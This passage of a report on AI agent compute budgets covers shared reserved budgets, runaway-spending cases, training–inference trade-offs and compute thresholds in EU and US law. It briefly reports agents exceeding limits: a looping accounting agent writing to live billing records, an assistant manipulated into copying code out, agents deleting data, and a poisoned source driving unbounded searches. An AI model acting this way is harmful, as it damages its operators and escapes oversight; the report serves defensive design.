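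However, less search is sometimes riskier. An agent that runs out of budget before it has checked the road restrictions may return a worse timetable than one that had time to finish, so the team should keep part of the budget for checking.

### What each kind of cap misses

Token caps are the most common limit in the examples so far, and they work well for an agent that only writes. In the timetable job, they do not count the work of the rented processors, which did nearly all of the computation. A cap on written tokens also does not count the tokens an agent rereads. The security organisation OWASP, as quoted by SC Media, gives an example in which the cost of each turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to $0.50 by turn 100, because the agent keeps processing a longer context. If the cost rises steadily, the session costs about $25. A limit of $1 per request would never trigger,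 even if forty such sessions ran at once and cost $1,000 in total.

A step cap limits how many times the harness runs its loop. It is a good defence against an agent that repeats itself, but it counts every step equally, however much work the step starts.

Elapsed time is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it doesn't reflect how much work happens at once. Time limits can also be too slow to prevent overspending. An accounting agent described below ran up a bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped it. A time limit also has to apply to rented machines, which can keep running after the agent stops.

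Counting tool calls comes closer to counting offloaded work, since a model must make a call to offload anything. But calls differ greatly in how much work they start. The first agent in the timetable job needed one call to run its program, one to look up the table, 20 to start the subagents and perhaps a few more to rent the processors and collect the results. A cap of 30 calls would have allowed the whole job but stopped a harmless agent from reading 31 short files. The harness may also record thousands of model calls as one tool call if a program makes them in a loop.

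Money is the broadest of these units because tokens and rented machines both have a price, but it leaves out anything the team doesn't pay for by use, such as its own 64 processor cores or a free outside service. A dollar limit also allows more computation when prices fall, and it works badly if the supplier reports charges late.

It makes sense to set several caps and stop the run when it reaches any one of them. For the timetable job, the team could limit tokens, processor-hours and dollars, and add a limit on steps to catch loops. But these caps still fail if each agent has its own set.

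### The arithmetic of per-agent caps

Suppose each agent may write 200,000 tokens and start ten others, and that chains of agents can go three levels below the first. The number of agents can reach

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

If all the agents use their full allowance, they write about 222 million tokens. Each agent stays within its cap, but the job uses more than a thousand times the figure the overseer wrote down.

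| Levels below the first agent | Most agents possible | Most tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 11 | 2.2 million |
| 2 | 111 | 22.2 million |
| 3 | 1,111 | 222.2 million |
| 4 | 11,111 | 2.2 billion |

Each extra level multiplies the total by about ten. Cutting the number of helpers per agent from ten to five reduces the three-level total to 156 agents and 31 million tokens. Removing one level instead reduces it to 22 million tokens. The table's figures also depend on each agent starting at most ten helpers during its whole life. If the limit is ten at a time, an agent can start a new helper whenever one finishes, so the total number of agents has no fixed limit.

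About 90 per cent of the agents are on the lowest level. The first agent gets reports from its ten helpers and may never receive anything directly from the other 1,100.

These totals still leave out programs and rented machines. At the earlier estimate of 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, writing 222 million tokens takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a third of what the eight rented processors did in ten hours. If each of the 1,111 agents could also rent processors, tokens would account for very little of the total compute.

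### A shared budget, reserved in advance

The remedy is a shared budget, one allowance from which the first agent and everything it starts must draw. It works as follows:

1. The overseer sets an allowance B for the whole job. The harness keeps a running record of the amount spent, S, and the amount reserved for work in progress, R.
2. Before the harness starts a program, a rented machine, a model call or a subagent, it works out m, the most that this piece of work could use. For a model call, that is the length of the prompt plus the cap on output. For a rented machine, it is the hourly price times the hours until automatic shut-off.
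3. The harness starts the work only if S + R + m ≤ B, and adds m to R.
4. A subagent can use only what the harness reserved for it. If it starts helpers of its own, their reservations come out of the same amount.
5. When the work ends, the harness removes m from R and adds the amount actually used to S. Anything left over becomes available to the rest of the job.
6. If there isn't enough left, the harness refuses to start the work. The agent can ask for less, wait for other work to finish, or return what it has.

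No piece of work can use more than its reservation, so the job can never use more than its budget B, however many agents it involves and however many levels of helpers they start.

Suppose the team allows the timetable job 5 million tokens and $600. The first agent and its 20 subagents each reserve 200,000 tokens, or 4.2 million in total, leaving 800,000. If the subagents use only 150,000 tokens each, they return a total of 1 million. A subagent that wants to start ten helpers has to divide its own 200,000 tokens among them, so extra levels of delegation no longer raise the total. The eight processors cost about $478 for ten hours at the October price, so the harness reserves that amount and sets the machines to shut down after ten hours.

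The method depends on m being a true maximum. A program without a time limit or a machine without a shut-off time has no maximum, so the harness should refuse to start either. The harness also has to check the balance and make the reservation as a single operation. Otherwise, 20 subagents could check at the same moment, each see $50 left and each start a $50 job, committing $1,000 in total.

Reserving tokens can also waste budget. If agents reserve 200,000 tokens and typically use 20,000, most of the budget goes unused while the harness rejects other work. Smaller reservations that an agent can renew waste less, but a subagent may then run out of tokens halfway through its task. The team will have to adjust the sizes after watching a few jobs. It should also set aside some of the budget at the start for checking the result, saving the work so far and shutting down machines.

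### Why a check after spending comes too late

Some harnesses add up the cost after each piece of work and stop once the total passes the limit. This is simpler, but the work that exceeds the limit has already run. If k pieces run at the same time and each can cost up to m, the job can overshoot by up to km. For example, 20 subagents that can each spend $20 can overshoot by up to $400, whatever the limit.

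*Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes test runs at Bartak's own small software company, where a one-cent ceiling took effect only after estimated use had reached 47.8 cents in one case and 40.0 cents in another. These were estimates of usage under a subscription, not bills, and a one-cent ceiling is smaller than any practical budget. But the records illustrate how a ceiling can take effect after the limit has been passed, and Bartak concedes that the company's protocol had wrongly called the ceiling a reservation.

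Alerts and billing reports are slower still. The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute, so it would have spent more than $12,000 by the time a 15-minute alert reached anyone. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, therefore argues that the check should run before each paid action.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

The running record should meet de Macedo's requirement that a harness's controls work whether or not the model follows instructions. No agent should be able to write to the record, change the limit, or edit the code that checks it. The harness should also hold the passwords and keys for paid services and call those services itself when an agent asks. If an agent holds its own cloud credentials, the harness may not detect what the agent rents, so the cloud provider has to enforce the limit.

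A limit on the account or key is still worth having, because some spending doesn't belong to any run. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on criminals who resell access to AI models using other companies' keys. In one case they made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim was charged nearly a million dollars. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also had a key stolen. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker used it for about three weeks and consumed model credits worth about $600,000. Budgets on the victims' own runs would not have counted this spending, but a spending limit on each key would have capped it.

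TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that Forcepoint, a data security company, recommends budgets for each key, user and team. Forcepoint also recommends "circuit breakers", which stop a run automatically when it passes a limit on steps, depth or cost. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh thinks the harder problem is deciding who should notice, since security staff rarely look at cloud bills and finance staff rarely look at how agents work. When the harness stops a job, it should therefore notify a named person who can decide whether the job continues.

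### What the runaway cases show

The best-documented case of an agent overspending without an attacker involved comes from *AI Risk and Resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, as reported in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, generating about $50,000 in charges and disrupting live business transactions.

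Churchill adds that the agent's task was to reconcile anomalies in the accounting ledger of a global financial services company. It came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem. At roughly $3.30 a call, a $100 budget would have stopped it after about 30 calls. The company is unnamed and the account comes from a firm that sells security services, so outsiders can't check the details. We also can't tell from one case how often this happens.

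In a Forcepoint simulation, a research assistant agent looked up a topic in a source that an attacker had altered so that every answer listed more topics to investigate. Without limits on depth or calls, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02.

Forcepoint chose both the 500-call stopping point and the price of two cents a call, so the comparison is less striking than it looks. A stopping point of 5,000 calls would have made the limits look ten times as effective. Singh told SC Media that costs could keep growing in a live system without a cap, but Forcepoint has not yet seen this happen outside its demonstration. An agent that stops after one lookup has probably done very little research. The simulation shows that limits can stop a runaway search, but not how to set them so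 that ordinary searches still finish.

OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models moved "unbounded consumption", its term for uncontrolled use of resources, from tenth place to sixth. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes carried 75 per cent of the weight and data from 6,639 incidents the other 25 per cent, and attributes the rise to the voters. The new ranking is therefore good evidence that people who build these systems worry more about runaway use, but weak evidence that it has become more common. The list also covers applications that use models as components, while OWASP has a separate list for agents.

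### Harm that fits inside the budget

A run-time budget does not prevent harm that takes little computation, such as deleting a database, which can take one command. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security company's review of incidents, counts 137 in which AI agents did real-world damage. Its chart and text give different breakdowns, but 65 to 69 of the incidents were deletions of data or code, and only 10 to 19 were financial harm, which includes runaway bills. The collection may not be representative, but even if its proportions are far off, a spending limit would not prevent most of the damage.

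Permissions matter more than budgets in these cases. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant's testers got a company's AI assistant to copy sensitive code to an outside account using access it already had. The accounting agent had permission to write to live billing databases, although Churchill argues that it needed only to read the ledger and propose corrections. A $100 budget would have saved most of the money, but the first 30 calls could still have changed real records.

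Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. If the budget runs out after the agent has cancelled the old delivery bookings but before it has made the new ones, customers get no deliveries. The harness should treat both changes as one piece of work and reserve enough budget to finish it. Alternatively, the agent should only propose changes, and a person or a separate program should apply them.

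A budget for each job also fails to limit total use across repeated jobs. An agent that saves its notes can continue its work in the next job, so ten jobs of 5 million tokens can search as far as one job of 50 million. Unless somebody reviews the work between jobs, the team needs a weekly budget as well.

The harm an agent can do within a fixed budget changes over time. If the supplier replaces the model with a better one, or the agent starts from a larger table of earlier results, 5 million tokens may be enough to find plans that used to take 50 million. The running record would not show this change, because the extra computation took place before the job began.

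## Trading training compute, inference compute and stored results

An agent can reach a given level of performance through computation done at three different times. A developer can use more computation in training. A user can let the agent write more, search longer or make more attempts while it runs. Or someone can work out a result in advance and save it for the agent to look up.

Game-playing programs have combined training compute, inference compute and stored results in different ways for decades. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions per second, while DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which relied on trained neural networks, examined far fewer. An overseer who caps only one of these resources needs to know how much of another would make up for the cap.

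### Exchange rates between training and inference

Researchers usually state these rates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Andy Jones measured an early one in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero chooses each move by searching a tree of possible continuations, guided by a neural network. Jones could therefore vary the computation used in training separately from the computation used per move.

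Playing strength rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the rate was the same on every board size. Extra search during play could also replace training at a predictable rate. This surprised Jones, who had thought of play as needing much less compute than training. The trade is probably possible because a search must find a good move for only one position, while training must improve play across all of them.

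Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiments. For weak agents, about 40 times as much search (1.6 orders) made up for cutting training compute to a tenth. Close to perfect play the rate almost reversed, and 13 times as much search (1.1 orders) replaced 40 times as much training. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared. They also surveyed other techniques and estimated what extra inference could save in language tasks:

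| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row covers work such as writing programs that must pass automatic tests. It is the least certain row, because Villalobos and Atkinson extended their curve over twice the range of the data behind it.

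A developer can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute each run needs. Pruning, for example, removes the least important parameters and retrains the rest. If each round removes 20 per cent, getting down to a tenth of the parameters takes about 4.5 times the training compute, and each run then takes about a tenth of the compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for combining the two:

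effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, and a user then runs the model with 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one pre-trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26. Ord rounds this up to 10^27. Under a law that counts only training compute, the figure would still be 10^24.

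The figure of 0.7 falls within the range Ord draws from the earlier work, in which one order of magnitude of inference is often worth 0.5 to 1 order of pre-training. In the example, 0.5 gives 10^26 FLOP and 1 gives 10^28, a hundredfold difference. The rule also has no ceiling, so it would count a millionfold increase in inference as 4.2 orders of pre-training even if the model could not use the extra tokens. In a later version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord adds that the gains often level off after a few orders.

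Newer models seem to trade at a similar rate, but the evidence is rough. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark results and concluded that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders more inference compute. That is about 0.7 orders of training per order of inference, which matches Ord's figure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a reference score, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders rather than 1.4. Tokens also take less computation on a smaller model. If the models with less training had a third of the parameters, they used only about five times as much inference compute, or 0.7 orders more. The models probably also differed in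 ways other than training compute.

### Why the rate varies and where it levels off

Extra inference compute can replace the most training compute when answers are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that, with unlimited automatic tests, repeated attempts at programming problems can save three orders of magnitude of training compute by using six more orders of magnitude of inference compute. If the system may submit only ten answers, it can save only one order of magnitude of training compute by using 1.45 more of inference compute, because it has to choose among its attempts without knowing which are correct.

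Extra inference is a poor substitute for missing facts. A model that never learned a bridge's weight limit won't deduce it by thinking longer, but one look-up would supply it. Ord suggests that inference helps most on tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning or that take them a long time.

The gains level off partly because the early attempts solve the easy problems. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 22 attempts give it a 90 per cent chance overall. If its chance is one in 100,000, the same result takes about 230,000 attempts. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a simple mathematical model in which the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as

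k^(−β_eff)

The exponent β_eff, which describes how quickly failures fall as attempts increase, grows with training until it reaches a limit that depends on how hard the problems are. Halving the failures takes four times as many attempts when the exponent is 0.5, and twice as many when it is 1. Levi therefore recommends putting compute into training until the exponent stops rising, and then into more attempts. The model behind this advice is linear and assumes perfect checking. Levi tested it only on image labels and on a small language model that learned school mathematics from a larger one, so it is better suited to explaining the pattern than to predicting how a particular system will perform.

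Levi's result also shows a weakness in any fixed exchange rate between training and inference compute, since training can make each unit of inference more productive. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which was released at the same time and had nine times the training compute. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much score per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more per extra token on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model benefits more from extra tokens when a task is easy enough for it.

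With a poor judge, drawing more answers can make results worse, not just stop improving them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studied systems that draw several answers and use a second model to choose among them. In its theory, more answers keep helping if the judge is accurate, but if the judge is inaccurate enough, there is a best number of answers, and drawing more increases the error. Its tests with small language models on mathematics problems also found a best number. A longer search for timetables has the same problem when the checking program is missing a weight limit.

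The ceiling can still move. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off in every half-year period, but on most benchmarks the number of tokens models could use before that point grew over time.

### Training a model for many attempts

Most of these studies take a trained model as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, instead ask which model a developer should train if it will make many attempts at each problem. One of their two methods predicts the loss L, a measure of error, as

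L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

subject to 6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters in the first line are constants fitted to test results. The terms in N and D come from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Developers often reduce that law to a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. The term in k is new. C_train is the training budget, and C_inf is the inference budget for each token position in an answer, summed over all attempts.

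Halving the parameter count N doubles both the number of attempts that the inference budget covers and the number of tokens that the training budget covers. The developer has to weigh these gains against the ability lost by using fewer parameters.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They compared the best conventional model with the best "overtrained" one, meaning a smaller model trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla recommends. Both had 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 for inference. The table below shows the result on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The training tokens and attempts in the table follow from the two budget formulas.

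| | Overtrained model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens | 115 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 3,100 | 21 |
| Attempts per problem | 27 | 2 |
| Problems that at least one attempt solved | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The overtrained model solved nearly twice as many problems without exceeding either budget, so the budgets alone do not predict performance. Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, though some scores were tiny, such as 0.14 against 0.07 per cent on a set of school science questions. The version of the law shown above, fitted only to conventional models, predicted the overtrained models' results with an average error of 2.8 per cent. Overtrained models also scored higher after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, with 56.1 per cent against 29.0 on SciQ, another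 science test.

These models are very small by commercial standards. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10^25 FLOP of training, almost 400,000 times the largest run they tested, and plan to check the results at larger scales. Developers already seem to be moving toward smaller models for a different reason: they are cheaper to serve. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size, relative to what Chinchilla recommends, has been halving about every 15 months.

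### Saving results in advance

Agents constantly use stored results through prompt caching, in which the provider saves numbers that the model computes for each token at every layer. For the model in the compute account, with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, a standard design stores 1.6 million numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for 500,000 tokens of contracts takes 1.6 terabytes, although the text fits in 2 megabytes. Many newer designs store much less.

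Reading those contracts takes 10^17 FLOP. If 20 subagents need them before the cache expires, a shared cache avoids 19 of the 20 readings and saves 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used to generate all of the subagents' output.

A chess endgame table is a more durable stored result. It lists the outcome under best play for every position with only a few pieces left. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. In 2012, researchers in Moscow completed tables for up to seven pieces, which took about 140 terabytes. A later set, Syzygy, needs less than 20 terabytes for the same positions, partly because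 it stores less about each one.

A program with such a table plays these endings perfectly with almost no computation. Limiting its thinking time would not affect its play there, and would not measure the supercomputer time used to build the table. With eight pieces on the board, the table has no entry, so the program has to search again.

Martin Hellman showed in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980) that a partial table can also be useful. Breaking a cipher with N possible keys by trying them all takes up to N operations. Storing the result of every key for a chosen message would make the search instant but takes N entries. In Hellman's method, the attacker first links keys into long chains, in which the output from one key determines the next, and saves only the two ends of each chain. To find an unknown key, the attacker extends a chain from the intercepted output until it reaches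 a saved end, then recomputes that chain from its beginning. The time T and memory M are related by

T × M² = N²

Using ten times the memory cuts the time by a factor of 100. For the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with about 7 × 10^16 keys, the attacker can set both the time T and the memory M to about 1.7 × 10^11. Preparing the chains takes about as many operations as one full search. An ordinary search finds the key about halfway through on average, so the preparation takes about as much work as finding two keys that way. The method sometimes fails because the chains don't cover every key.

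An agent can also prepare results while nobody is waiting. Overnight, the scheduling agent could summarise new contracts and work out timetables for the orders it predicts. If preparing a timetable takes as much computation as producing it on request, this saves computation only if the team uses each timetable more than once on average. But it can still save the team time. If the agent prepares ten timetables and the team needs one, the team gets it immediately, though the agent has done ten times as much computation.

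Idle-time work happens between jobs, so no job's budget covers it, and the overseer should give it a separate one. Each saved note should also include its date and inputs, so that agents on later jobs can tell if it is outdated.

### Training search results into the model

A developer can also store the results of a search in a model's parameters. Distillation trains a model to produce directly what a slower system produced with more computation. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. In Ord's account, it started with an untrained network. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, each using the network thousands of times per move to guide a search. The search chose better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the games' winners. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which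 produced better games to learn from.

After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero's network could no longer improve by imitating its own search. With search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, and the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had moved much of the search into the network's parameters, but the remaining gain of more than 2,000 points still required searching during play.

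The same method might work for language models. A developer would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process. Ord warns that this could level off quickly or need ever larger models, and counts the lack of any visible success at a laboratory by October 2025 as evidence against the method. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the conditions for it now exist, because the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. But estimates of this decline vary enormously, and cheaper reasoning doesn't show that anyone has made the method work.

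Distillation also shifts compute from inference to training. If the scheduling agent trains a small model on its best timetables, that model may propose good timetables in a few hundred tokens.

### When a table pays for itself

Suppose the agent can work out a regional timetable by writing 200,000 tokens, which takes 4 × 10^16 FLOP. Alternatively, somebody spends 10^18 FLOP on a table that covers the usual combinations of orders. The agent then needs about 200 tokens to look up a timetable, or 4 × 10^13 FLOP. If P is the cost of the table, d the cost of a fresh derivation and l the cost of a look-up, the table pays for itself after

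n = P / (d − l) = 10^18 / (4 × 10^16 − 4 × 10^13) ≈ 25 uses

| Times used | FLOP per use, including a share of the table | Compared with a fresh derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^18 | 25 times as much |
| 25 | 4 × 10^16 | The same |
| 1,000 | 1.04 × 10^15 | 1/38 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 × 10^13 | About 1/980 |

The calculation assumes that the table always has the answer. If it has the answer only half the time, and the agent works out the rest, the table breaks even after about 50 uses. If the team has to rebuild the table each month because depots and contracts change, it needs those 50 uses every month to break even.

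A cap on each query counts only the compute used for the look-up, which is a thousandth of what a fresh derivation needs and a 25,000th of what building the table needs. If the overseer allows 10^15 FLOP per query, the cap blocks the derivation, which needs 40 times that much, but allows the look-up, which uses 4 per cent of it. Both give the team the same timetable. The agent could also build the table within the cap by spreading the work over 1,000 queries, so the team needs a limit on total compute here too.

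### Charging past computation to present use

How much of the table's 10^18 FLOP to attribute to one timetable depends on the decision being made. An agent choosing between a look-up and a fresh derivation should ignore the compute used to build the table, because it can't be recovered. Someone deciding whether to build the table should count all of it and weigh it against the expected number of uses.

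The simplest way to budget for the table is to count all the compute used to build it once, under the job that builds it. Each later job's total then includes only its look-ups, so nobody counts the same work twice. The team could treat building the table as a job with its own allowance of 10^18 FLOP, which somebody has to approve before the work starts. This doesn't work if the table came from outside the team. The compute account should then estimate the compute used to build it or mark the amount as unknown.

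Comparing two suppliers' efficiency requires dividing the compute used to build a table among its uses, and a supplier can make its figure look better by overestimating those uses. A supplier that expects a million uses can attribute 10^12 FLOP of the table's compute to each timetable. If the team turns out to be the only customer and uses the table ten times, the true figure is 10^17 FLOP, 100,000 times as much. Suppliers should therefore divide by the uses so far and also publish the undivided total. In a capability test, the undivided total matters more, because the agent had the whole table available even if the tester asked only one question. Leaving out the total would credit the model with uplift that came from the table.

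A trained model raises the same problem, because its parameters are also the result of earlier computation. Ord writes the lifetime compute of a model approximately as

C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

where d here is the number of questions that users ask and I is the number of tokens per answer. With 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, the answers overtake pre-training after 10^10 questions. Ord simplifies the formula by leaving out the constants. With 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each inference token, the crossover comes at 3 × 10^10 questions. At that point, each answer's share of pre-training equals the computation used to write it.

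Ord argues that inference, unlike training, costs money at every use, so its cost can't be spread over later uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. The contrast with training is also weaker when an agent stores an answer and reuses it, because the cost of producing the answer can then be spread over those uses. The compute account should list such an answer as a stored result, with a pointer to the job that produced it.

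## Training-compute thresholds in law

Ord's formula for lifetime compute has one part for producing a model and another for answering questions with it. The main laws on advanced AI count only the first part. A company that trains a model with more than a set number of operations takes on extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California. The timetable job used about 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP after its model's training had finished, none of which would count towards either threshold.

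### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence.

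Computation counts toward the threshold if the provider used it to improve the model before deployment. The Act's preamble gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. Synthetic data is training material that a model has written, so producing it is a form of inference. Generating text therefore counts if the developer does it to make training data, but not if a customer asks for it.

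The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative line at 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video, so a chess program above the line would not qualify. The guidelines let providers estimate training compute in two ways. The first works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the top speed and the share of that speed achieved. For 10,000 graphics processors running for 90 days at half of 10^15 FLOP per second, this gives

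10,000 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method estimates compute from the model's design and the number of tokens it processed. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 65 trillion tokens takes the same amount of compute. A regulator with the records for both methods can check one against the other.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. Adding a harness, a code interpreter and 20 subagents involves no further training, so it doesn't count toward this limit, however much it improves the results.

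Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can consider the tools a model has access to when deciding whether to designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk. But the computation those tools use doesn't count towards the threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing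 catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The computation counted toward California's threshold includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the model, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list omits generating synthetic data, which the EU counts. It also omits harnesses, which probably don't count as modifications because they change the software around the model rather than the model itself.

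The 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP run above would trigger the EU's presumption but would not make its developer a frontier developer in California. Changing California's threshold would probably take new legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

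New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that its legislature first passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. A distillation rule addresses a gap in compute thresholds, because a small model can learn from a large one without using much training compute of its own. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

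*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act with Britain's emerging non-statutory code and a US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. None of the three addresses inference.

### The case for a training line, and the objections

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see training compute as an easy first filter for picking out models for closer study, with precautions based on the results of that study. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. An outsider can also check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran.

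Even if this case is right, it matters how many dangerous models the filter misses. The developer spends some money on unnecessary tests when the filter picks out a harmless model, but a dangerous model that it misses may go unexamined until something goes wrong.

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, identify four ways to produce a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or run a model with far more inference compute than usual. Counting rules can cover the first three by adding the earlier computation to the later, as California does for fine-tuning. This doesn't work for the fourth, which involves no extra training.

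Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the system makes up the difference by sampling repeatedly or reasoning for longer. At Ord's rate, where a tenfold increase in inference compute substitutes for 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, that would take about 700 times the usual inference compute. This is expensive for a product with millions of users, but someone who needs one answer could afford it.

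In Ansari's summary, Sara Hooker makes the broader argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, meaning that more compute does not always bring more risk. If she is right, counting compute more accurately will not fix the thresholds, because compute itself is a poor guide to risk. Ansari concludes, more moderately, that thresholds remain a useful first screen but do not govern anything that happens after training.

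Ord points out that fixing this by adding inference compute to the total would change what the law regulates. A training threshold applies to the model, which is above or below the line for everybody, whereas inference compute depends on how each customer uses the model. The scheduling team might run a model for an hour while another customer runs it for a month, and only the second use would cross the line. The developer could not know before release which customers would cross it, and could not run the safety tests on their behalf. Regulators would have to monitor customers' use of models, which raises privacy problems that counting training compute avoids.

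### Twenty ways to govern a running model

Ansari's *Beyond Training* describes twenty mechanisms that regulators could use if they turned to inference. Some monitor what a model is doing, some verify claims about it, and the rest enforce limits on it. Ansari rates each from 1 to 4. A 1 means a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production, a 2 means it needs two to three years of integration, a 3 means it needs five to ten years of research, and a 4 means it exists only as an academic idea.

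The technology behind fifteen of the twenty is in production today, but the ratings cover only whether it is available, not whether a regulator could rely on it. For example, a provider that bills by the token already counts tokens, but its bill doesn't prove to an outsider that the count is complete or that the named model produced the tokens.

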